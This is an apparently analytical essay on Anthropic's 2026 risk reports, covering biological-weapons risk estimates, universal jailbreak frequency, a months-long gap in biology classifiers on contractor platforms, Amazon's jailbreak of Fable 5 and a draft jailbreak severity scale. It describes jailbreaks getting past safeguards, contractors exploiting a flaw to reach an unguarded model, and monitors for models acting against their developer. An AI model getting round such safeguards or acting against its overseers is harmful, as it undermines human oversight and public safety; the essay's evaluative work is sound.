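| Middle | 3.2% | 3.2% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

(The middle row is an illustration. It uses the geometric midpoint of each range, which is as many times larger than the lowest value as it is smaller than the highest.)

The high estimate is 400 times the low one. The ranges for attempt and success each contribute a factor of 10 to that gap, and the range for use contributes a factor of 4. Evidence about attempts or success could therefore narrow the estimate most.

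Evidence that an attempt is under way would raise the estimated risk most for someone who had thought attempts were rare. Suppose investigators proved that one of the ten actors was trying to build such a weapon, but learned nothing about the other nine. With the lowest values, the expected number of attempts would rise from 0.1 to 1.09, and the risk would rise about elevenfold, to roughly 1 in 1,800. With the highest values, expected attempts would rise from 1 to 1.9, and the risk would nearly double, to about 1 in 26.

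The five cases don't come close to such proof. They justify at most a small increase in the probability of an attempt, because states with no weapons programme also fund research on viruses and toxins. Anthropic cites more direct evidence from the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic's 1% to 10% may still be compatible with that judgement, because a state can maintain a programme for known weapons without trying to create something worse than any past pandemic. Governments are also better placed to investigate the question, and Anthropic has acknowledged that they know more about what threat actors intend.

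In this chain, a model would affect the probability of success. If Claude doubled every actor's chance of success, the total risk would double, to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 25. But nobody can work out that multiplier from a grant application that Opus 5 wrote in an hour. Saving time on paperwork may make almost no difference to a project that takes years in the laboratory, while one good answer to a problem that had stopped the project could make a large difference. Similarly, thezvi isn't much worried by the 1.42-fold uplift found in one study that Anthropic cites, but would be worried by a tenfold acceleration or by a model that let people do things they previously couldn't do at all.

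The cases provide no evidence about whether a state that had such a weapon would use it. The bird flu case does raise the possibility of a damaging accident, which Anthropic notes is a risk of this kind of research. But the chain begins with an attempt to make a weapon, so an accident during sincere public-health research falls outside it. If Claude speeds up such research, it could add to the danger without changing any of the three probabilities.

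thezvi also distrusts the way the chain makes a catastrophe look unlikely by multiplying several small numbers, especially when it has only three links. One objection is that Anthropic's chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. Another is that actors who expect to succeed are more likely to try. If AI doubled both the chance of success and the chance of an attempt, the risk would quadruple, to about 1 in 13 at the high end. thezvi also thinks that the figure for use is far too low, particularly for accidental release, given the history of such accidents.

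Even the existing high estimate, a risk of 1 in 50 per decade, is serious. That is about 0.2% a year, and thezvi reports that Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic gives the example that a 1% annual chance of another event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2% chance of something ten times as damaging would mean twice that. At the low end of the range, the expected damage would be 400 times smaller, or very roughly a billion dollars a year.

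It is unclear whether the August estimates already reflect the five cases. The report covers events up to 15 July, and Anthropic had discovered the bird flu researcher and banned the chikungunya, venom and toxin users in May. But neither thezvi's long review nor Constantin's article mentions these users, and Anthropic didn't publish the case studies until September. If Anthropic took the cases into account when it chose its ranges, raising the probabilities because of them would count the same evidence twice.

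### Judging the higher threshold

More attempts would make a catastrophe more likely without bringing any model closer to the novel-weapons threshold. Only evidence about what a model contributed could show that it had reached that threshold.

The wording of the threshold affects how much such evidence counts. The threshold used to require that a model "significantly help" threat actors, but now requires that it stand in for scarce experts. Constantin reports Anthropic's August finding that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Saving a virologist two weeks of writing might count as significant help, but it doesn't replace one of the few hundred specialists Anthropic has in mind. thezvi accepts expert replacement as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route to a weapon.

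Tests with experts measure the model's contribution more directly than the cases do. For its February report, Anthropic had PhD-level biologists use Claude Opus 4.6 to plan a difficult virology task. Their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the level of ability it feared. Specialists who questioned the model for two days found that it made research faster and broader, but that it didn't consistently produce original ideas and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

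That weakness may matter less in real use, because the five users were trained scientists who could judge which of Claude's ideas were worth pursuing. thezvi also points out that an attacker may be stuck on a single technical problem and need no strategic advice. The cases could show which tasks such people bring to a model. Anthropic could then give similar but harmless tasks to scientists with and without Claude, and ask reviewers to grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

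Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the September cases by objecting that the public was relying on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction. He called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is the most detailed outside assessment of the threshold, and it concerns the tests. It agrees with Anthropic that the model probably didn't cross the novel-weapons threshold, but it finds the evidence thin. Most of the evidence consists of judgements by experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the result may understate what the model can do. They also found no sign that Anthropic had let an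 independent group check its conclusions about biological and chemical risk, although it had done so for other risks.

Because so few experts were involved, one or two different opinions could change the overall impression. The misuse records can't replace the experts' judgements, but an independent reviewer could examine both. For example, the reviewer could check whether the experts' low opinion of a model's scientific ideas also applies to the hypothesis that Opus 5 supplied for the orthopoxvirus application.

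In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model in that review, had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The September cases couldn't have provided that warning, because none of the five biology users had used a Mythos-class model.

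## How monitoring data entered Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Records of what users do should matter more for known weapons than for novel ones, because Anthropic no longer relies on its models being too weak to help with known weapons. In February 2026 it acknowledged that its stronger models might already meet the known-weapons threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company now treats several Claude models as able to give such help. The remaining question is whether someone planning an attack can get that help despite the safeguards. Anthropic hardly used its enforcement data to answer this in February. In August it raised its estimate of the risk after finding a large body of use that its biology classifiers had never checked.

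### Weeks of help

In its February report, Anthropic reasons that making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer. A jailbreak that works for one afternoon, or that makes the model's answers vague or wrong, would be of little use. Anthropic therefore concentrates on what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work on question after question within the subject and leave the quality of the answers largely intact.

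On this view, the risk depends mainly on how often such a jailbreak is available. Anthropic repeats an earlier estimate that a publicly known one (findable by an ordinary internet search) would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. That could be as many as 36 to 73 days a year, so the estimate is reassuring only because Anthropic expects to close each jailbreak soon after it appears, which would force an attacker to keep finding new ones. An attacker who saved up questions for the days when a jailbreak was available would lose time but might still finish.

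Anthropic also considers attackers who find or buy a private jailbreak, misuse the account of a customer exempt from the classifiers, steal the model, or ask questions that seem harmless. It judges each of these routes less likely than a public jailbreak, and rates the overall risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

### Evidence about jailbreaks, not about users

Most of the evidence comes from people whom Anthropic pays or invites to look for weaknesses. Its bug bounty offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and more than 100 are active in an average month. Other outside testers also attack the classifiers. Anthropic hires threat intelligence firms to search the open and hidden parts of the internet for stolen access keys and jailbreaks that people are offering.

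Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic did not learn of any publicly known universal jailbreaks. The hired firms found none in private forums either, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may not have gained access to the right ones. The bounty hunters and testers did find some universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. In limited testing, most of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse.

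All of this evidence concerns the tools an attacker might use. The published argument contains no count of bans or flagged exchanges, and no estimate of how many users have tried to get help with a weapon. "Threat intelligence" here means watching markets for jailbreaks, rather than the investigations of individual users behind Anthropic's misuse reports. The report does mention usage policy enforcement, but as one of the protections for weaker models.

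Leaving out the number of classifier hits was reasonable. A jailbreak that fully succeeds gets past the real-time classifier, so it produces no hit. The user may have triggered the classifier in earlier, failed attempts, but the number of such attempts is weak evidence of how many people eventually succeeded.

### The demotion of offline monitoring

Offline monitoring, in which slower but more accurate classifiers check stored exchanges, could have supplied the missing information. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report included offline monitoring in its plan. According to the passage quoted in February, it could identify jailbreaks that people were using and measure how often they discovered new ones. The February argument depends on a quantity close to this rate of discovery.

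By February, however, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it hadn't found the method "actionable enough to prioritize". It doesn't explain further, but a plausible reason is the low base rate of dangerous exchanges. Even so, a monitor that is too noisy to catch individuals can still help check an estimate. If staff read a random sample of the exchanges it flagged each month and found working jailbreaks in several of them, the figure of one day in five to ten would be in doubt.

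Two detailed reviews of the August 2026 edition, by thezvi and by a security blog, mention no formal reversal of this decision. Anthropic has nonetheless moved back towards examining stored exchanges. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a move to keep data from the most capable models for 30 days, which would let Anthropic detect weapons projects and hacking campaigns whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic had already caught several attacks on its customers, made through compromised accounts or keys, only by examining many requests over time. It also kept investigating individual users, as the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) show. Neither practice measures how often people discover jailbreaks.

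Offline monitoring features prominently in the August edition, but for a different danger. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models to catch models that act against the company's wishes. According to rud.is, one monitor covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions that models take through common coding software, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week. thezvi reports that the filter used to select them cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases lost most of the real problems. Readers need figures like these to judge any search for misuse, including the one Anthropic had to run on its contractors' conversations.

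### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. Its biology classifiers did not run on any of the platforms used for this work from May 2025, when it first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Constantin explains that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer.

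Apart from a product for US government users with security clearances, the February report lists up to 10,000 exemptions that Anthropic deliberately granted to one life sciences company and a few hundred to other users, all after manual vetting. There were almost five times as many contractors, and only the outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic now says that many vendors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker it worries about in connection with known weapons. Such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

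One of Anthropic's routine checks might have revealed the problem. In February, Anthropic described regular tests that send identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to confirm that each blocks the same content. It did not list the contractor platforms among the services tested, and it later acknowledged that its February report had not considered them as a place where risk could arise. Offline monitoring might have exposed the gap sooner, but only if it had included these platforms.

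In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### Why the rating rose

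Anthropic searched the contractors' conversations afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse. It considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk in the real world. Yet it changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", and according to thezvi it also rates the current risk as low, although the gap had closed in April. (News coverage concentrated on a separate increase, in the risk from misaligned models, which Anthropic attributed to incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

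The February rating was a claim about every likely route by which an attacker could get sustained help, so an open route makes it wrong even if nobody used it. A footnote in the February report says that if the classifiers go down and the model answers harmful questions, Anthropic will treat this as somewhat like a period when universal jailbreaks are available, "although worse". Applied to this case, that rule means contractors had something worse than a universal jailbreak every day for eleven months, while Anthropic had assumed that universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five. Only 50,000 people could use this route, far fewer than could use a public jailbreak, but that is still a large group to leave out of the rating.

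This accounts for the correction to February but not for the rating in August, when the classifiers were running again. Here Anthropic's reason is that the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist which it hasn't found. The effect on the estimate can be large. Let *p* be the probability that a serious gap exists without the company's knowledge, *C* the risk if there is no such gap, and *G* the risk if there is. Then

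expected risk = (1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × *G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unknown gap makes the risk 20 times higher. If *p* is 2%, the expected risk is 1.38 times *C*. If one embarrassing discovery raises *p* to 20%, the expected risk rises to 4.8 times *C*, about three and a half times what it was, even if no attacker used the gap that was discovered.

thezvi thinks Anthropic is worried about exactly the right thing, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect enormous numbers of exchanges. Another example in the same review supports this. Anthropic ran tests in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and it noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

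### What a search that finds nothing can rule out

How much comfort to take from the search depends on how many real cases it would have caught. Call that share *d*. If the number of cases varies by chance around an average of *m*, the search will find *m* × *d* of them on average, and the probability that it finds none is *e*^(−*md*). This probability falls to 5% when *md* is about 3. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any average above

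*m* = 3 ÷ *d*.

If the search catches half of all real cases, the limit is 3 ÷ 0.5, or six.

| Share of real cases the search catches | Highest average number of cases not ruled out | Highest exact number of cases not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 15 | 13 |
| 10% | 30 | 28 |
| 1% | 300 | 298 |

The last column treats the number of cases as fixed. With four cases and a search that catches half of cases, the probability of missing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With five cases it is about 3%, so finding none rules out five. The simple formula is a little more cautious than this method, but the two nearly agree when the search is poor.

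Several steps determine *d*. According to rud.is, Anthropic searched the transcripts it had retained, but Constantin reports that the search covered every message the contractors sent. If some transcripts were not retained, the search would have missed any cases in them. Claude Sonnet 5 then had to flag the conversations that contained real cases, and staff had to recognise them. With invented success rates of 90% for retention, 70% for flagging and 80% for recognition, the search would catch 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about half, of the real cases.

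Anthropic could estimate the middle rate from its own red-teaming. If it knows how many red-team conversations sought dangerous biological information, it can calculate the share that Sonnet 5 flagged. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because some attackers hide their purpose more carefully than red-teamers do.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose the search catches 90% of attackers who ask openly and 10% of those who disguise their questions. If the two groups are equally common, *d* is 50% overall. If the search finds nothing, the upper limit on the average number of attackers is about three for the first group and about 30 for the second. A novice knows less about what ordinary research looks like, so the search is probably more informative about the known-weapons threat than about trained researchers like those in Anthropic's five published biology cases.

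The red-teaming transcripts are a weak spot. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 transcripts from red-teaming exercises, excluding those from Anthropic's own teams, but staff read only 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic had identified red-teaming as the job through which an attacker could have gained access, and such an attacker's questions would look like ordinary red-teaming. If the 30 came from the 378 and all were innocent, up to 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning at the same confidence level. Reading the other 348 would not take long, although it might be hard to tell a malicious red-teamer from a diligent one.

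Very few people want to make a biological weapon, so the most likely number of attackers among 50,000 contractors is zero, and none of these upper limits is a best guess. Suppose Anthropic expected an average of 0.1 attackers before it searched. If the search catches half of all cases and finds none, Anthropic should then expect 0.05. The expected number was already small before the search, so most of the reassurance still comes from the belief that attackers are rare.

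### Counting people and projects

The same result can look comforting or worrying depending on the unit. Six undetected attackers would be one for every 22 million exchanges, or one for every 8,300 contractors. The per-contractor figure is more relevant because the harm depends on whether one person or group succeeds, however many other conversations take place.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Anthropic cites in its February threat model, estimates how much harm such a person could cause. It considers AI that enables an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The study estimates that this increase would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a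 year, which implies about 1.4 million per epidemic.

Counting people also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking the gap did little harm, which is that most conversations were short. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, far more than the dozens of questions that Anthropic thinks a novice would need. Most of those exchanges were presumably routine work, but someone could have spread a weapons project over many short conversations, none of which would look like sustained help. To check for this, Anthropic would have to read all of each contractor's biology questions from the eleven months together.

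A record of that kind offers more chances to catch someone, but the chances may not be independent. A contractor might have 30 conversations about a weapon, each with a 5% chance of being flagged. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is 79%, and a search that finds nothing limits the average number of such people to about four. If the contractor uses the same disguise every time and Sonnet 5 either always detects it or never does, the probability stays at 5% and the limit rises to 60.

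The same problem arises when people work together. If a search catches half of all cases, the chance that it misses all six of a set of unconnected attackers is less than 2%. If the six belong to one group and share a cover story, the chance could be as high as 50%. It is therefore better to count projects than people, although projects are harder to identify. Anthropic would need to look for contractors who asked related questions, especially if they worked for the same vendor.

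### Is one conversation enough?

thezvi objects to Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks and, elsewhere in the same review, gives an argument that would support the objection. Sustained help probably is more dangerous than a single conversation, thezvi agrees. But an attacker may be held up by only one problem or a few, and one good answer could remove such an obstacle. A jailbreak that works on a single question would then be enough, and it wouldn't need to be universal.

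Anthropic had partly anticipated this in February. It acknowledged that a non-expert might draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, though it couldn't be confident either way. It argued that its classifiers are meant to block brief requests as well as long projects, and that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It said it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations turned out to be enough.

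Anthropic's assumption seems more likely to be right for novices. In its bioweapons planning trial, every participant made critical errors, and someone who doesn't know which step is wrong can't ask how to fix it. thezvi's argument applies better to a person with some laboratory training who knows where they are stuck. But the known-weapons threshold includes people with an undergraduate science degree, so it is hard to exclude all such people. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) is even more pessimistic, and concludes that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

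Much depends on this assumption. If an attacker needs only one conversation, a public jailbreak that lasts for one day is a serious danger, and the contractors' short conversations are not reassuring. The search also becomes less informative, because Anthropic has only one chance to notice the attacker.

thezvi makes another criticism that doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. Someone who claims to have defeated the classifiers may well have found a way around them, through a platform where they don't run, instead of a jailbreak that goes through them. The bug bounty tests only the second possibility. Even there, thezvi observes, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, seems to find new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other methods do. An absence of known jailbreaks is weaker evidence if a more skilled group regularly finds them.

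An outside reviewer could test much of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request an external review of the risk reports, but Constantin notes that it had not done so for the August edition. A reviewer could plant misuse conversations, some open and some disguised, among the contractors' transcripts and count how many Anthropic's method finds. This would replace the assumed 50% detection rate with a measured rate for each kind of attacker.

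## A shared severity scale for jailbreaks after the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic's argument about known weapons depends on highly effective universal jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks are less serious, and companies and governments have had no agreed way to grade their severity. In June 2026, all users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a disagreement over one jailbreak. Anthropic then published a draft severity schema with fixed levels and criteria for grading jailbreaks. Its grades could help a preparedness team only if they reflect what the model can do as well as how badly its safeguards failed.

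### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

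The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported Amazon's role the next day. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

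Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, described the finding as a narrow, potential jailbreak. The demonstration Anthropic had seen involved a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified withdrawing a model, essentially no developer could release a new one. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

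CNAS gives more weight to Anthropic's response, saying the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Two weeks later, CNAS still described the severity of the weakness as contested. The two sides had no agreed list of tools to compare Fable 5 with, no rule about how broad a jailbreak had to be to justify a suspension, and no deadline for a fix.

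Anthropic later tested the comparison and reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more dangerous results on harder problems.

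Anthropic regards the jailbreak as a borderline case because it believes the Amazon technique got into the "safety margin" of Fable 5's classifiers without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it. As with biology, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider than for any earlier model. With a wider margin, more harmless requests are blocked and so count as jailbreaks when they succeed. The number of jailbreaks can therefore rise when a company becomes more cautious, as can the number of classifier hits.

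To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags routine coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop).

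The government's criteria have not become much clearer since. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models' capabilities but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how officials would judge the next jailbreak of this kind.

### Four scores and five levels

Soon after the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines its level.

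| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or attacks |
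| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain is the same idea as uplift. It concerns expertise in cybersecurity, whereas ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. Unreliable output lowers the gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still needs that expertise.

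A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. For all others, graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the model has produced something dangerous enough on its own to need a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is available soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

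Anthropic means each level to be several times as serious as the one below, and describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". This affects what it means to add the scores. If they were true logarithms, adding them would amount to multiplying the quantities they represent:

log(*g* × *b* × *w* × *d*) = log *g* + log *b* + log *w* + log *d*,

where *g* is capability gain, *b* breadth, *w* ease of weaponization and *d* discoverability. The scale would then be closer to the traditional formulas for cyber risk than to the additive score for the 832 banned accounts. But a logarithm of 0 represents a factor of 1, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still collect points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic's separate rule for zero capability gain prevents this.

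The draft doesn't name an independent grader. Security researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews them. Anthropic has promised a specific response only for the most severe class. It will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

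Anthropic's example of that class is a jailbreak that people are actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. But none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak, so active use could affect the level only through a grader's discretion.

### Two invented jailbreaks

A jailbreak might let Fable 5 find one type of flaw in industrial control equipment that only a handful of specialists could otherwise find. Getting a useful result might take many skilled attempts, and only Anthropic and the researcher who reported the technique might know it. Another jailbreak might unblock dozens of ordinary hacking tasks on the first try and be easy for anyone to find online, but make the model only slightly more helpful than existing tools.

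The next table assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4, the range for capability gain.

| Hypothetical jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, strong help, secret | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Narrow, strong help, now public | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Broad, slight help, public | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

The broad jailbreak gets more than twice as many points as the narrow, secret one, and it would still score higher if the other three axes counted half as much. This ranking is a defensible guide to what Anthropic should fix first, because thousands of people could already be using the broad jailbreak, while nobody outside the company is known to have the narrow one.

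A preparedness team would want the two jailbreaks ranked in the opposite order, because the narrow one shows that the model can do something only a few specialists can do, and the broad one shows almost nothing new. The narrow jailbreak's total score also rises by four points when the technique becomes public, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

Graders' discretion helps only partly. A grader could raise the narrow jailbreak to CJS-4 if it had exposed a critical flaw in equipment that many power stations use, but couldn't lower the broad jailbreak's grade. Both might then receive high grades for different reasons.

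### The experience with software flaws

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the security company Intigriti, a non-profit called FIRST owns CVSS, and the latest version, 4.0, covers how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what damage would follow.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the comparison but warns against repeating the misuse of CVSS scores. CVSS gave software makers, customers and regulators a common language. Many organisations then used the score alone to decide what to repair first, although it measures severity, not risk. A flaw that scores 9.8 can pose little danger to a company that has disconnected the affected machine from the internet, while one that scores 6 can be urgent because criminals are exploiting it that week.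 The article cites research that found choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. It now uses a decision framework called SSVC, which considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS can give organisations the same coverage of risk as CVSS with an eighth of the repair work. But EPSS doesn't consider how much the affected system matters to its owner.

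A jailbreak's danger also depends on where the model is deployed. The same technique is much more serious against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot, and the four axes don't account for this difference.

Enforcement data could supply part of what CVSS lacked. Once a company understands a jailbreak, it can search stored exchanges for earlier uses, count the people responsible and see what they obtained. A jailbreak that 40 unconnected people had used before the fix would be more urgent than an equally severe one that nobody had used. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for only 30 days, so if someone had used a technique for 50 days before the company learned of it, the first 20 days of evidence would be gone. The search would also need to detect variations of the technique, and as with other searches, finding nothing would be only limited evidence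 that nobody had used it.

### Using a level to judge a threshold

Preparedness teams usually test a model with its safeguards removed, so a jailbreak can't add to the abilities they are judging, but it can reveal abilities that the tests missed. If an outsider gets expert-level work out of a model that had failed every internal test of the same skill, the company has reason to reopen its judgement. A low level on the severity scale isn't evidence that a model lacks such skills, because a very capable model can have a jailbreak that unlocks only trivial help.

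Even the capability score needs care, because it compares the model with other available tools, and those improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that led to the same model behaviour today would have no capability gain and be rated CJS-0.

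A moving baseline suits a team deciding what to fix today, but it can hide the fact that models are approaching a dangerous-capability threshold. Suppose several companies sold models that could break into well-defended systems without human help, and at least one of those models was easy to misuse. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in another company's model would give attackers nothing they couldn't already get, so it could be rated CJS-0. Yet all of these models might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, avoids this problem.

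It is also unclear when another company's model counts as widely available. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. If graders count any model an attacker can unlock for $300 as an existing tool, poor safeguards at one company lower the severity grades of jailbreaks at all the others. If they exclude such models, they overstate what the jailbreak adds for a determined attacker. The scale would need a rule on this, and each published grade would need to list its date and the tools used for comparison.

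The final level also leaves out most of what a threat model contains. A preparedness team reading only "CJS-3" would not learn the worst plausible outcome, what an attack requires or who might attempt it. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, starts from the worst plausible outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure. It advises companies to state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and to consider attackers ranging from novices to advanced, persistent groups.

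To use the grade as evidence about a threshold, a company would have to keep the four scores separate and record which model the jailbreak affected, what task the model completed, how often it succeeded and how much the user already knew. The narrow jailbreak in the example has the maximum score for capability gain, but it shows only that the model can find flaws, which is one step in the automated operations that OpenAI's High level covers. The company would still have to test whether the model could do the remaining steps.

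The severity level itself is better suited to decisions about safeguards. For example, OpenAI could specify that any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above triggers the safeguard review it has promised. Companies could also publish how long each serious jailbreak remained usable. Outsiders could then check Anthropic's February 2026 estimate of how often a public universal jailbreak is available.

That estimate concerned biological weapons, but the new scale covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold for it to inform. Anthropic does have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it has not yet proposed a public scale for them.

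### Who assigns the level

Because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, whoever sets that score has the most influence over the result. If the comparison with weaker models that Anthropic made in its own defence in June was right, the Amazon jailbreak had little or no capability gain and would be near the bottom of the scale. The criterion is defensible, since it would be strange to call a jailbreak critical when any free tool could do the same. But an official who distrusted Anthropic's comparison in June would have equal reason to distrust a CJS-0 rating based on it.

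*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) objects to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In their experience, companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to fix them and don't guarantee to act. Each company also uses its own criteria, which are often secret, so one may treat a finding as top priority while another barely reacts. Developers have a reason to give low severity grades because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing.

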